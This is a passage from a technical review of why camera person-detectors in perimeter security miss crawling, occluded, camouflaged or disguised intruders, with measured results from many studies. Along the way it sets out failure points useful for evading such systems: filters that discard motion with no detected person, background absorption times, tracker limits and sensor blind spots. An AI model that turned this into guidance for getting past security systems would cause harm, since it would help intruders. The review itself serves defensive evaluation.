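Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how hard it is to define "out-of-distribution". They brightened a set of small photographs in steps and measured how accurately a classifier named the subject. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These results don't establish the point at which the pictures became out-of-distribution. The classifier still got some of the brightest pictures right, and it got some unaltered ones wrong. One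 could define the term by a fall in accuracy below a fixed level, but the definition would then depend on the model, and it would be circular to say that accuracy fell because the pictures were out-of-distribution.

One solution is to decide before the test what counts as outside the detector's limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends using an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Anything beyond those conditions counts as outside, whether or not the system fails there. Axis' requirement that people be somewhat upright for some of its cameras serves a similar purpose. But such a statement describes the conditions the maker vouches for, which may differ from those in the training images. To test the explanation, it would be better to count the people in the training images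 who crawl, roll or lie down, and to publish the count before anyone runs the detector.

With the count fixed in advance, the explanation makes predictions that can fail:

- At the same apparent size and in the same light, the detector should miss rare postures more often than common ones.
- Adding labelled examples of crawling should reduce misses of crawling people, and should reduce them more than adding the same number of walkers does.
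- A detector trained mostly on crawlers should be comparatively weak on walkers. If it too does worse on crawlers, then crawling people are simply harder to detect, perhaps because less of the body is visible.

The second prediction is the most useful because testing it also tests the proposed repair. If a developer adds thousands of varied, correctly labelled images of crawling people and the miss rate does not change, a shortage of such images was probably not the cause.

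There is good evidence that unfamiliarity does not account for all misses. Zimmermann and colleagues tested YOLOv8, an earlier relative of the detector in the shop system described above, on COCO photographs similar to those it was trained on. At a score threshold of 0.5, it found only 64.3% of the labelled people. When they used three standard measures of unfamiliarity to reject images, the detection rate on the remaining images rose only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The detector found 66.1% of people in photographs with rain, snow or fog, which should be less familiar, but only 24.9% in sketches. A shift away from the training images can therefore reduce detection, but we cannot assume that it has done so in any given case.

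Zimmermann and colleagues cite an older analysis in which small size and concealment by other objects were the main reasons detectors missed people in ordinary photographs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by what was hiding them, because detectors are expected to miss people more often when they are behind other people or objects.

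In a perimeter system, problems outside the detector can also cause misses that look like failures to recognise an odd posture. An investigator with access to the camera's intermediate results can check for each of these problems.

| Possible cause | What to check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| High alarm threshold | The detector's scores for the missed person, frame by frame | Boxes in the right place with middling scores |
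| Size or shape filter | The boxes before and after filtering | A box with a good score that the filter deleted |
| Distance | The same behaviour nearer the camera | The gap between walkers and crawlers closes |
| Poor light or contrast | Whether a human can see the person in the same frames | The human cannot see them either |
| Unfamiliar posture | Standing and crawling people of the same size in pixels, in the same light | The gap remains, and shrinks after training on crawlers |

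A missed detection can have more than one cause. The detector may give someone a score of 0.6 because their posture is rare in the training images, and the system then raises no alarm because the installer set the threshold at 0.8. Lowering the threshold would catch that person, but it would not show that the training data were adequate. If the detector finds a person and a filter then removes the detection because it deletes every wide bounding box, the filter caused the miss, not the training data.

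### Why people cope better

A lack of examples is not enough on its own to cause a miss, because people usually recognise a human figure even in an unfamiliar posture. Most of the Marines' methods would have been new to a sentry at the traffic circle, but he would surely have noticed two men somersaulting towards him.

Comparing the detector with a human guard is somewhat unfair. An adult has watched children crawl, gymnasts tumble and actors hide in boxes, so these behaviours are less unfamiliar to a person than to a network trained on six days of walking. A guard can also reason that a cardboard box cannot cross a road on its own. But human guards have weaknesses too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguise deceive people.

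Experience probably doesn't explain the whole difference between people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues report that people recognise an object faster in its expected surroundings, but are affected much less than networks when those surroundings are missing. Networks also tend to rely on surface texture where people rely on overall shape, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

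When training images fit several rules, a network's design helps determine which one it learns. The network that sorted stars and moons by position was a simple type in which every input connects to every unit. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned to sort them that way. A detector that misses crawling people may therefore need a different design as well as more footage.

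## Unusual postures and movements: what has been measured

The obvious fix is to train detectors on more footage of unusual behaviour, which researchers tested for pedestrian detection almost ten years ago. They were worried about self-driving cars failing to detect a child running into the road. The problem is much the same with someone crawling towards a fence, because in both cases the person is in plain view but the training images contain few people who look like that.

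### Falls and dangerous riding

For *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang and Ramanan (2017) searched Google and Baidu for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider". They added some pictures from an existing collection of human poses to make a set of 951 images called Precarious Pedestrians. The images show people tripping, children running on the road and motorcyclists riding dangerously. Some show people looking at their phones as they cross, which is risky but not a particularly unusual posture. Huang and Ramanan drew the bounding boxes by hand, then trained on half the images and tested on the other half.

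They set each detector's threshold to produce 0.1 false positives per image, or one wrong box in every ten pictures, and counted the people it missed. The best detector trained on Caltech, a standard set of street scenes, missed 54.5% of them. Their own detector, RPN+, missed 58.8% when trained on Caltech and 42.5% after training on synthetic images and real unusual ones.

At five frames a second, one wrong box in ten pictures means a wrong box every two seconds, which is a lot for a security camera. The tracker and filters would have to remove nearly all of them. A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of wrong boxes, but the detectors would have missed even more people.

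Posture may not account for the whole 16-point improvement. The new images come from the web and contain more people, cyclists and motorcyclists than Caltech's. RPN+ may have improved partly because it had trained on similar images. Huang and Ramanan do not report misses by posture, so nobody can separate the two effects.

### How a second network picked the synthetic images

Fewer than 500 training photographs is very little for a neural network, so Huang and Ramanan rendered more with Unity, a game engine. Rendering is easy, but random settings produce many scenes that look nothing like real accidents. They used a second network, a discriminator, to pick the realistic ones:

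1. The game engine takes a list of settings, z: one of 1,726 backgrounds, four to eight figures chosen from 20 models, and each figure's position, angle and moment in an animation such as running or jumping, plus the lighting. It draws the picture G(z). Because the engine places the figures itself, the boxes around them cost nothing.
2. Huang and Ramanan trained the discriminator D on 500 real images and 1,000 rendered ones. For any image x, it outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real.
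3. They rendered another 8,000 images and kept those with the highest estimates. They called these "imposters". About 500 worked best, roughly as many as there were real training images.
4. They trained the detector on synthetic images, then on the real images and the imposters together, and finally on the real images alone.

Training the discriminator makes the following sum as large as possible, and choosing the imposters makes it as small as possible:

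average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over rendered images.

A rendered image with a discriminator score of 0.1 contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1. An image with a score of 0.9 contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3, so the selection favours it. Generative adversarial networks use the same objective but train the image generator as well, whereas here the game engine stays fixed and only the choice of settings changes.

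The discriminator scores each image as a whole, with no separate measure of posture, so it may score a scene higher because the lighting looks right. It also doesn't take the bounding boxes into account, so the last stage of training uses only real images.

The miss rates for different training schedules show where the improvement came from:

| Training images, in order | People missed at 0.1 false positives per image |
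|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 83.5% |
| Real unusual images only | 72.4% |
| Synthetic, then real | 48.5% |
| Synthetic, then real and imposters together | 46.0% |
| Synthetic, then real and imposters together, then real | 42.5% |

Training only on the real unusual images produced a worse detector than training on Caltech, even though the test images were similar to the unusual ones. Relevant examples evidently don't help much when there are so few of them. Most of the improvement came from training on ordinary synthetic images first. The imposters and the last stage together improved the result by another six points.

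The adapted detector did poorly on Caltech, a result Huang and Ramanan call "lackluster" without giving a figure. They suspect that the boxes in the two collections differ too much in size and shape. They did not try training on Caltech and the unusual images together, which a camera maker would probably want to do. A supplier who retrains a detector on crawling people should therefore test it again on people walking.

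The detectors ranked in the same order on rendered images as on real ones. That would be useful to a buyer, because rendering a crawling figure is cheaper than filming one. But the paper's own detector had trained on images from the game engine used for the rendered test, which gave it an advantage there. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how many people each detector would miss at a real site.

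### Creeping, crawling, stooping and climbing

Unlike Huang and Ramanan's work on pedestrians, *PDIWS* (Nguyen, Le and Hoang, 2023) presents thermal images made specifically for intrusion warning. The researchers took about 1,000 pictures of men creeping, crawling, stooping, climbing or, in a class called "other", strolling. They pasted the men into 50 backgrounds from places such as school gates, hospitals and parks, which gave them 2,000 images for training and 500 for testing.

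A thermal camera turns temperature into brightness on a scale that differs for each picture, so the software converts each man's pixels back to temperatures and redraws them on the background's scale. It then blends him into the background by copying mainly the differences between neighbouring pixels rather than their absolute values, which hides the edge of the cut-out.

The best detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 95.5%. A detection counted as correct if the posture label was right and the detector's box had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the hand-drawn box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

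To compute average precision for one posture, the testers sort its detections from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose the test contains two crawling men, and the detector returns three "crawling" boxes. In sorted order, the first and third boxes are right and the second is wrong. Precision is 100% when the detector has found the first man and 67% when it has found both, because two of its three boxes are then right. The average precision for crawling is the mean of these two values, about 83%. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for the five postures.

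The mAP of 95.5% depends partly on whether the detector names the posture correctly. Finding a crawling man but labelling him "creeping" lowers the score, although the alarm would still be useful to a guard. Nor is the mAP the percentage of intruders the detector would find at the threshold an installer would choose. At a stricter overlap of 0.75, the best mAP was 90.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of detector and network and scored each posture separately. In ten of them, crawling scored higher than "other" at an overlap of 0.5. Climbing had the lowest score in nine. Crawling people do not seem inherently harder to detect than strolling ones, at least in these images. That counts against one of the rival explanations in the previous section, though the class "other" may be harder to label.

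Some of the high score could come from recognising cut-outs of men already seen in training. Nguyen and colleagues made 2,500 images from about 1,000 pictures of men and 50 backgrounds, so they had to reuse both, and they do not say whether they kept the men and backgrounds in the test images out of the training images. If they paired men with backgrounds at random and then split the images at random, almost every test background would also appear in training, as would the man in about 86% of the test images.

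The result shows that detectors can learn these postures from images made in the same way as the test images. It leaves open whether they would detect somebody rolling, which isn't among the classes, or a stranger crawling at another site. It also does not measure false alarms on an empty strip at night, because every image contains a pasted intruder.

Nguyen and colleagues also did not label people who were already in the backgrounds. The detectors missed these people in the test, as one would expect with incomplete labels. The proposed solution is to label everyone.

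### Taking lying people out of the training set

In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) directly tested the effect of missing training examples in an experiment with rescue robots. They recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. They used a colour camera, a thermal camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. They trained ten detectors on all the training data, then trained them again after removing everyone who was lying down.

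The table gives average precision, as a percentage, for three of the ten, with lying people in the training data and then without them.

| Detector and sensors | All postures | Walking | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint: lidar only | 53.4 → 49.4 | 62.5 → 62.6 | 23.8 → 0.1 |
| BEVFusion: lidar and colour camera | 60.5 → 54.8 | 62.6 → 71.0 | 22.3 → 0.2 |
| PaintFusion: lidar and both cameras | 65.4 → 62.4 | 68.0 → 69.3 | 18.4 → 0.2 |

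The score for people lying down fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 for all ten detectors. Overall scores fell much less, and one detector's rose. A smaller training set does not easily explain the drop, because the scores for people walking mostly held steady.

This experiment is the clearest evidence so far that missing examples can cause the failure, but it is weaker evidence about plain cameras because every detector in it used lidar. The test also counts a detection only if its three-dimensional box fits the person well. If a detector finds a person lying down but draws an upright box around them, the test counts a miss, though an alarm system might still have reported a person. Kramer and colleagues do not separate these cases from complete misses.

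Scores for standing people also changed, although nobody had removed any standing people. CenterPoint's fell from 21.9 to 11.1, while another detector's rose from 23.9 to 40.1. Changes of that size in a single posture may partly be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why ten detectors' scores fell to almost zero.

The detectors were still not good at finding people lying down after those people were put back into the data. The best score for lying down was 23.8, compared with 71.0 for walking. The training and test images came from different parts of the same recordings, and this overlap in locations should have made the task easier.

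### Posture separated from size

A detector could miss a kneeling person just because they look smaller than a standing one. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, tested this for construction robots. They rendered 200 building-site scenes with figures standing, then again with the same figures kneeling, squatting or bending in poses taken from real footage.

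The detector was YOLO11s, the model in the shop system described earlier, further trained on 200 construction photographs. It found 54.6% of the standing figures. When the figures changed posture, its detection rate fell by about 17 percentage points.

For 130 figures that were not crowded together or cut off by the edge of the picture, Agarwal and colleagues then matched the heights:

| Comparison with standing figures | Change in detection rate | 95% interval |
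|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | −29.2 points | −38.1 to −20.8 |
| Standing figures shrunk to match | −17.7 points | −25.6 to −10.2 |
| Posed figures enlarged to match | −24.6 points | −33.3 to −16.4 |

Size therefore explains part of the difference, but a large gap remains. Posture changes both the outline of the body and how much of it is visible, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested whether training on such poses would close the gap.

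Replacing the original computer-generated people with different ones, still standing, raised the detection rate by about 17 points. The choice of figures mattered as much as the choice between standing and kneeling. Tests on rendered intruders should therefore use the same figures when comparing postures, and the absolute detection rate should not be expected to hold at a real site.

Smaller changes in posture also affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports that pedestrian detectors missed people more often when their legs were aligned, as they often are when someone waits at a crossing, than when their legs were apart. This may be because the detectors rely on the shape of walking legs, but stationary people may also differ from walkers in other ways.

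### Getting unusual people into the training data

A company can film many kneeling people but filter them out of its data before training. Agarwal and colleagues at Gritt Robotics, whose robots operate on solar construction sites, use software that finds people in site footage, estimates their joint positions, and discards anyone whose estimate is too uncertain. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only 2.2% of the people it kept.

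Workers in low poses were probably more common in the original footage than in the images that passed the filter. Agarwal and colleagues looked for them using four methods, which included checking the shape of the box around each person and the general appearance of the image. By all four methods, people in low poses passed the filter less often than everyone else, at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate. The methods can mislabel people, and nobody has checked them by hand on the rejected images.

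Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping a good bounding box for training the person detector even when the estimated joint positions are poor. This seems sensible and takes little effort, though they have not tested it from start to finish. It would not recover people the software failed to detect. A new detector trained on examples collected by an old one may therefore have the same blind spots.

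The variety of the added footage seems to matter more than the number of hours. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) compared training sets for software that recognises falls in short video clips. They scored the software by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. A model trained on Le2i, a set of staged falls, scored 100% on other clips from that set and 58.8% on videos of genuine accidents. Another, trained on UP-Fall, dropped from 72.9% to 16.9%. PDIWS's high score could drop similarly on real intruders.

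Schneider and colleagues got a score of 52.3% on genuine accidents by training on the largest staged dataset alone. Combining all eight staged datasets raised the score to 61.2%, with only about a quarter more footage. They then used a video generator to make 12,000 clips, each with a different person and scene. Training on these 17 hours alone gave 64.2%. Adding some genuine accidents to the staged and generated clips raised the score to 76.0%, so artificial footage did not fully replace genuine footage.

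*Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) tested a small YOLO11 model, fine-tuned to find people and their postures, on 237 indoor images. The model found 96% of people in abnormal positions, such as lying or sitting on the floor, and 98% of people in normal positions. Of its detections, 86% of those labelled abnormal were correct, compared with 95% of those labelled normal. Indoor scenes are easier than a dark field, but the result suggests that a detector can learn to find people on the floor almost as reliably as people standing up.

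### Whether large pre-trained models have solved the problem

Most detectors in this section were first trained on fairly narrow collections of images. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) cites a figure that even in the COCO photographs, about 85% of the people are upright. Newer models train on far more varied pictures and text from the web. They include open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever the user names in words, and vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture or video. Their training data may include many more people crawling, tumbling and lying down.

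Using a larger model can help on its own, even when the training data is COCO. Ono filmed himself on a swing and ran five sizes of YOLOv5, an older detector, on 300 frames. The largest reached an average precision of 97.6%, almost the same as its 97.8% on ordinary scenes. The smallest reached 76.2%, down from 86.4% on ordinary scenes. The test covered only one man on one swing, and Ono counted detections with confidence scores as low as 0.01, far below any sensible alarm threshold.

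The larger model also needs more computing power. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, it took 2.7 seconds per frame, while the smallest took 0.2 seconds. A camera with a specialised chip would be faster, but a manufacturer may still have to choose the small model, which performs less well.

Ono also simulated a search and rescue, using empty clothes laid on the ground as the targets. The best YOLOv5 model reached only 53.8%, but because nobody was in the clothes, this does not measure how often a detector misses people lying down. Ono's own method looks for clothing instead of a human shape, using the light that each pixel reflects in four bands of colour. It scored 95.7% on the swing but only 34.0% on ordinary scenes, partly because it merged people who stood close together. It relies on daylight, and he offers it as a supplement to ordinary detectors.

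The strongest evidence that broad pre-training helps comes from falls. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) tested models on nine groups of fall videos, excluding each group from training when testing on it. Without being trained on falls for the test, the vision-language model InternVL3.5 would rate a clip with a fall higher than one without about 94% of the time. Extra training on the other groups raised the figure to 96%. A system that first estimated people's postures with a YOLO11 model scored 80%. Perhaps it lost track of people as they fell, but the systems differed in too many ways to tell.

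Schneider and colleagues found something similar on real accidents. Two vision-language models without special training scored 67.8% and 68.0% at recognising falls, slightly better than the best smaller model that had not trained on such accidents. They did badly at recognising people who had fallen and were still on the ground, labelling 95–97% of them as "lying" on UP-Fall. That mistake would be serious in a nursing home, but a perimeter system only needs to detect that a person is there, which the models apparently did.

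These tests are easier than detecting intruders at a fence in one important respect, because the model doesn't have to determine whether a small dark shape in the grass is a person. It classifies what a person in a video is doing, and almost all the available labels describe human actions.

Agarwal and colleagues tested that decision, and their result is the best evidence on the other side. They ran OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, on their rendered scenes with the prompts "person" and "worker". Its detection rate fell by 14.7 points when the figures knelt or bent down, not much less than the 17 points for YOLO11s. When the figures' heights were matched, OWLv2's rate fell by 10.0 points. Among the 130 uncrowded figures, the intervals for OWLv2 included zero, so that drop could be due to chance. The results for the full set of 968 figures still suggest that far broader training did not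 remove the problem.

There is hardly any evidence about people who are upside down, as Marines are partway through a somersault. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) gives one example. Gemma-3, a vision-language model, correctly described an upright portrait of an old man. With the picture on its side, it described a proboscis monkey, and with the picture upside down, a gorilla. One portrait is not enough to judge by, though the mistake resembles the home camera's "bear" alert.

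A vision-language model can also miss someone because of the question it is given. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) describes such a model monitoring a home through a thermal sensor with 32 by 24 pixels. The model reported no false falls in 76 hours, while two detectors trained for the task reported 14.2 and 23.9 a day, but the trained detectors caught more of the visible falls. Because the test was short, the model's result is also compatible with a true rate of almost one false alarm a day.

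The same model did not report a person who was already on the floor, even when they lay there for about twenty minutes, because the prompt specified a collapse. Adding a separate question about whether someone was on the floor fixed this. Similarly, a model prompted to detect people walking into a protected area might miss someone crawling into it. The prompt's wording partly determines what triggers an alarm, as a threshold does in an ordinary detector, so it needs just as much testing.

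Broad pre-training has probably reduced the weakness, especially when the person is large and clear in the picture. It has not been shown to remove the weakness entirely, and there is very little evidence about distant people in poor light.

No published study appears to have tested a current open-vocabulary detector or vision-language model on intrusion footage and reported its misses by posture. In 2022, Lohani and colleagues still listed crawling and creeping among the poses that make people hard to detect. They knew of only one dataset made specifically for intrusion detection, i-LIDS. It includes people crawling and rolling towards a fence, so researchers with access to it could measure how often these newer models miss such postures without filming anyone.

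## People hidden behind objects or disguised as something else

A person who crawls in plain view is visible to the camera, but the cardboard box hid the two Marines under it, and the man with the fir tree showed little more than his face. Training the detector on more postures would not have changed what the camera recorded of them.

### Occlusion, camouflage and disguise

Discussions of these failures often conflate occlusion, camouflage and disguise. Occlusion occurs when something between the camera and the person hides part or all of the body. A camouflaged person is in view but resembles the background. A disguised person looks like another class of object.

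If the box covered the Marines fully, they were completely occluded. They were also disguised, because the camera recorded what looked like an ordinary box. Someone who crouches behind a crate already on the site is occluded but not disguised, and the crate does not move.

The fir tree occluded most of the man and disguised him as a tree. It would also have camouflaged him in a wood, where one more fir is easy to overlook, but not on bare tarmac. The uniforms in Root's drone experiment provided only camouflage.

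All of these are improvised. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) instead reviews patterns that people compute specifically to make a detector fail.

### Why more pictures of people cannot fix the box

Suppose a camera photographs an empty box, and then the same box with someone completely hidden by it. If the two images are identical, any detector that works on single images will give the same output for both, even if it uses a larger network or is trained on more photographs of people.

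Labelling occupied boxes as people would not help either, for the same reason that it doesn't help with distant crawling figures that look like foxes. If one box in a thousand has somebody inside, the most accurate score a detector can give a box that looks like the rest is 0.001, and an alarm threshold low enough to catch the intruder would also trigger an alarm for every delivery.

A real box may leave feet showing below the rim, and a detector could learn to look for them. The man disguised as a fir tree is even easier to detect this way, because his face was visible. Training on images of people behind branches might help the detector find him, if he was close enough for his face to fill more than a few pixels.

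Movement distinguishes a box with a person inside from an ordinary box, but many perimeter systems detect that movement and then discard it. The motion stage marks the changed pixels, the person detector finds no person there, and the system ignores the patch. Manufacturers added this filtering step to prevent false alarms from foxes and blowing litter.

### Partly hidden pedestrians

The best recent figures come from street scenes. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele et al., 2026) tested YOLOv8x, a large detector, on KITTI, a set of images taken from a car and labelled with how much of each pedestrian is hidden. The detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely occluded ones. Occlusion may not explain the whole gap, because the occluded pedestrians were also farther away, averaging 16.9 metres against 13.2.

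The miss rate at a fence could be quite different. On 350 frames from streets in Lagos, a detector trained on KITTI reached a mean average precision of only 44.8%, down from 88.1% on KITTI. What hides people also differs from place to place. Other pedestrians, which *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* counts separately from objects in the scene, probably hide few people at a fence at night. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* describes a closer match, in which a low, wide obstacle such as a vehicle leaves only the head and upper body in view.

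*DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows images in which an ordinary detector responds weakly or not at all to people behind obstacles. Lowering the detection threshold would recover only the weak responses. The images illustrate the advantage of a rival detector, so they don't show how often either failure occurs.

An obvious remedy is to cover parts of the pedestrians in the training images. Onyenweaku's team tried this and raised mean average precision by 4.1 points on KITTI's hard cases, but did not improve it on CityPersons, another collection of street scenes. They simulated occlusion only where more than half of the person remained visible, so the experiment provides little evidence about training for heavier concealment. They also gave a detector estimated distances as an extra input, which made it less accurate.

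They had more success with a different task, which was to work out whether a person the detector has already found is partly hidden. The method compares two estimates of distance. One comes from the height of the detector's box:

distance from height = f × S / h,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, S is the height of a typical pedestrian (1.83 metres in this data) and h is the height of the box in pixels. The other estimate, d, comes from a network that judges distance from a single image, and it is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box.

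For one fully visible pedestrian, the distance estimated from height was 10.5 metres and the distance to the nearest surface was 10.7 metres. For another, behind an object, the estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 metres, because the nearest surface belonged to the object in front. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives d × h / (f × S). Since f and S are the same for everyone in the footage, comparing d × h is enough, and a low value suggests occlusion. This product ranked a heavily occluded pedestrian below a fully visible one about 91% of the time, and a partly occluded one about 78% of the time, without any training on occlusion.

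A sterile zone should have nothing to stand behind, so a low value would be suspicious and might justify a lower alarm threshold for that track. But pedestrians the detector missed never get a value. The method also assumes that people are standing. If someone crawls and their box is a third as tall, the method estimates that they are three times as far away, and they look occluded. This mistake may be harmless in an alarm system, since the operator would want to check on both crawling and occluded people.

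### People who match the background

Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, pasted a picture of one man into photographs of Dutch dunes and an Amsterdam street and varied his suit. They ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fairly old detector, on the images. Its mean confidence score, counting misses as zero, was 0.63 when the suit's colours came from the surrounding scene and 0.77 when they came from the other scene.

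These mean scores cannot be converted into detection rates. A mean of 0.63 could come from scores near 0.63 everywhere, or from scores of 0.9 in 70% of the places and misses in the rest. The first experiment in the series also accepted detections with scores as low as 0.0001, far below any alarm threshold an installer would set, and the next experiment kept most of the same settings.

Six people then looked for the man in 64 of the pictures. They generally took longer on pictures where the detector's confidence was low (a rank correlation of −0.65), so camouflage that hampers people tends to hamper the detector too. Root's account of the Marines in camouflage left open whether a human would also have missed them, but these six people failed to find the man in only four of about 1,500 trials, and their average search took less than a second. The comparison favors people, though, because they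 knew there was a man in every picture, while a guard who has watched an empty strip for six hours does not expect to see anyone.

At close range, the detector's results no longer matched those of the human observers for one high-contrast pattern that disrupted the outline of the body. The detector had trouble with this pattern in both scenes, but the human observers did not.

Van der Burg and colleagues also filmed a man in a woodland uniform walking through a forest for 59 seconds. The detector found him in the vast majority of the 950 frames, even though it analyzed each one as a separate photograph. Its scores dropped when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree. In this film, posture and occlusion seem to have mattered more than the uniform. A system that needed to detect him in only a few frames would probably have raised an alarm.

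Detectors can also train on camouflaged people. Truong, Tran and Phan (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Synthetic Data Refinement for Lightweight Military Camouflaged Object Detection*, used MHCD2022, a set of 3,000 images of camouflaged people and military equipment. Two small YOLO models did much better on people than on vehicles:

| Model | Average precision, people | Average precision, military vehicles |
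|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| YOLOv9t | 86.4% | 34.7% |

The number of training examples cannot fully explain YOLOv8n's scores. People made up 76% of the labelled objects in the training images, while there were only 145 military vehicles. But warships were even rarer, at 129, and YOLOv8n scored 66.8% on them. Truong and colleagues added rendered images and real ones restyled to show other weather. Every mixture raised YOLOv8n's overall score but slightly lowered its score for people, to between 82.7% and 85.0%, so a buyer interested in detecting people would need that score separately.

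For *CPD-UAV* (2026), researchers at a Chinese police engineering university flew a drone 20 to 80 metres above people in low-contrast clothing, some crouching or under foliage. They retrained seven models to mark the pixels belonging to a person. The best scored above 0.93 on a measure of how well the marked area matches one drawn by hand, where 1 is perfect. Models still missed some of the people who appeared smallest in the images. The drone's view from above also differs a good deal from the view of a camera on a fence post.

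The same benchmark shows that another measure, mean absolute error, can be misleading because it averages the error over every pixel. If a person fills 0.5% of the image, a model that marks nothing misses the person but has an error of only 0.005.

Camouflage research is also less useful to a site owner because it rarely counts false alarms. *CAMotion* (2026), a benchmark for moving camouflaged objects, notes that most researchers who use an older collection take only its 5,066 images with a camouflaged object and leave out its 3,000 empty backgrounds. A model that reports an object in every image would do well on that selection, but almost every frame a perimeter camera records is empty. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) offers a better test because its 16,245 images include 3,050 empty scenes and 4,195 images of uncamouflaged objects.

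The closest test to the fir tree disguise uses vehicles instead of people. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collects 303 images of camouflaged military vehicles, 93 of them under foliage. Most are close-ups with the vehicle clearly visible, so they are easier to detect than a man with only his face showing. There appears to be no published detection rate for people who carry branches or boxes.

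### Movement, and things that should stand still

Van der Burg and colleagues used mainly still images because movement makes camouflage less effective against both machines and people. Camouflage can still partly hide a moving person, since background subtraction may mark only scattered patches of someone whose clothes match the grass, or too few to count as an object.

In the box and tree cases, movement is most useful when combined with information about the site. A system could store a list of the objects in the protected area and mark which ones cannot move by themselves. If a crate was beside the gate at ten o'clock and ten metres nearer the building at midnight, the system would raise an alarm even though it had not detected a person. This rule is narrower than an alarm for any unexplained movement because it applies only to objects the software can recognise and look up.

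Wind is the main difficulty, because it can carry an empty cardboard box across a yard. Trees sway, so the software has to ignore the branches and check whether the base of the trunk has shifted. Staff move crates during working hours, so someone has to keep the list up to date. The software also can't look up an object if the classifier has no label for it.

Slow or interrupted movement causes trouble too, because the stored background gradually absorbs whatever stops. Under the updating rule given earlier, an object that has been still for n frames makes up

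1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

of the stored picture. With α at 0.01 and five frames a second, the object is half absorbed after 14 seconds. With α at 0.0001, this takes about 23 minutes. A system could keep both pictures and compare them. Anything in the fast one that is missing from the slow one has arrived recently, even if it is motionless now. The price is more false alarms, since the comparison also picks out parked vans, fresh snow and shadows that have moved with the sun.

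### Following someone out of sight

A tracker can help when a person is visible before they are hidden. Someone who walks behind a seven-metre container at 1.4 metres a second should reappear after five seconds. The shop system described earlier would have stopped tracking them after about one second.

The longer a tracker keeps the track of a hidden person, the more likely it is to match that track to someone else. If the person's speed while out of sight could differ from the tracker's estimate by half a metre per second, the tracker has to search 2.5 metres either side of the predicted position after five seconds, and 30 metres either side after a minute. By then almost anyone who comes into view would match, including a guard on patrol.

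Simply counting people may be more reliable. If one person went behind the container and nobody came out, somebody is probably still there, and the system can report that without predicting where they will emerge. The same reasoning would work for the box if the camera had recorded two people getting under it, because their tracks would end at the box before it moved across the traffic circle.

Tracking through occlusion depends on an earlier detection. If a person was already under a box when it came into view, the tracker has no track to continue. If the detector found the person clearly inside the protected area, the alarm should normally have gone off already. Tracking through occlusion therefore matters most when someone disappears before the alarm rule's minimum duration has passed, or is first visible outside the zone.

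### What other sensors add

An ordinary camera records reflected light. Near-infrared cameras do too, with a lamp whose light people cannot see, so they extend the view into darkness without solving occlusion or disguise. Lohani and colleagues add that they attract insects and spiders, which cause false alarms. Other sensors measure different physical quantities:

| Sensor | What it measures | Effect of a box over the person | Weakness |
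|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from surfaces, which depends mainly on their temperature | Cardboard blocks most of the body's radiation | Needs a clear view, like any camera |
| Radar | Radio waves reflected by objects, which give distance and speed | The moving box and person still reflect them | Rocks can block it, and moving plants can trigger it |
| Lidar | The time a laser pulse takes to return, which gives distance | It records the shape and movement of the box | Needs a clear view |
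| Buried pressure tube | Weight on the soil above it | None, since the person weighs the same | Covers only a narrow strip of ground |
| Taut-wire fence sensor | Movement of a fence wire | None, once the person disturbs the wire | No warning before contact with the fence |

A thermal camera could work well against the fir tree disguise, since warm skin would show between the branches, and against a uniform that matches the grass only in colour. It would help little with people hidden by the box. The pressure tube contains fluid, and according to SEN, a security trade magazine, the pressure rises when someone walking above compresses the soil. The person's appearance makes no difference. A microphone might also have helped at the traffic circle, since Root could hear the pair giggling.

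The most relevant measurements come from Sandia, an American government laboratory that develops security for nuclear sites. Its software, Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), combines several sensors and uses a target's movement to distinguish intruders from natural causes of alarms. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) lists radar, passive radio reception, lidar, sonar and video among the sensors it can combine. This approach suits the problem of the windblown box because rain and shaking leaves set off scattered alarms, while someone heading for a building sets off a series of alarms along the way.

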